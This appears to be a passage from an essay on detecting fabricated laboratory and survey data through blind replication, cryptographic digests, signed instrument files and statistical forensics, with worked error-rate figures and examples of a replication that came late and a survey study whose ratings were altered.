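A second laboratory provides a stronger check, especially if it uses a different method. Another plate reader might repeat an error caused by a drug that glows, but an instrument that measures the heat released during binding would not. The first laboratory could send coded tubes, including some drugs with known values of K, so that the second doesn't know what to expect. Before the laboratories see each other's results, they can exchange cryptographic digests of their complete raw files, so that neither can adjust its readings to match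 without the other noticing.

Suppose a second laboratory confirms 90% of honest results and, by chance, 5% of fabricated ones. With the same 1,000 datasets, it would confirm 882 honest results and 1 fabricated result, so only about 0.1% of the confirmed results would be fabricated. It would fail to confirm 98 honest results and 19 fabricated ones. Like a missing signature, a failed replication is a reason to look more closely, not proof of fraud. Replication has an advantage over signatures because a fabricator can get a valid signature every time by putting dye in a plate reader but doesn't control the second laboratory.

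Replication is expensive and often comes late. A well-known 2002 study reported that people did better on tasks with separate deadlines. *Psychological Science* published a failed replication in 2026, and Data Colada described evidence of fraud in the original data at about the same time. The evidence came from spreadsheets that a doctoral student had received by email in 2006 and kept.

Even a prompt replication may have little effect. *Is Economics Self-Correcting* examined replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments and went on citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found serious problems. Replicators and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still held. Linked records could help with the citation problem, because software could trace a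 doubtful dataset to every paper that used it and warn readers.

Statistical forensics looks for patterns that real data would rarely contain, and it needs no new experiment. In the survey study, participants rated how "dirty" a networking event made them feel and also described it in their own words. One person who wrote "dirty" had a rating of "not at all dirty" in the posted file. Someone had changed these ratings for 104 people, and among them, those with more negative ratings used more positive words. In the version on the survey company's server, the ratings and words agreed, so whoever changed the ratings had apparently forgotten to change the text.

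Signed files can improve such tests. If the plate reader has signed thousands of plates, an investigator can compare the variation between identical wells on a suspicious plate with the reader's normal variation. Real readings are noisier than many forgers expect. As with other detection methods, anyone who knows the test can prepare for it. AI can learn to spot tiny duplications in chemical spectra, as Schneider notes, but it can also generate spectra without any. An AI tool with access to the signed files could imitate the reader's noise, and then only the frozen tubes or a second laboratory could show that the measurement never took place.
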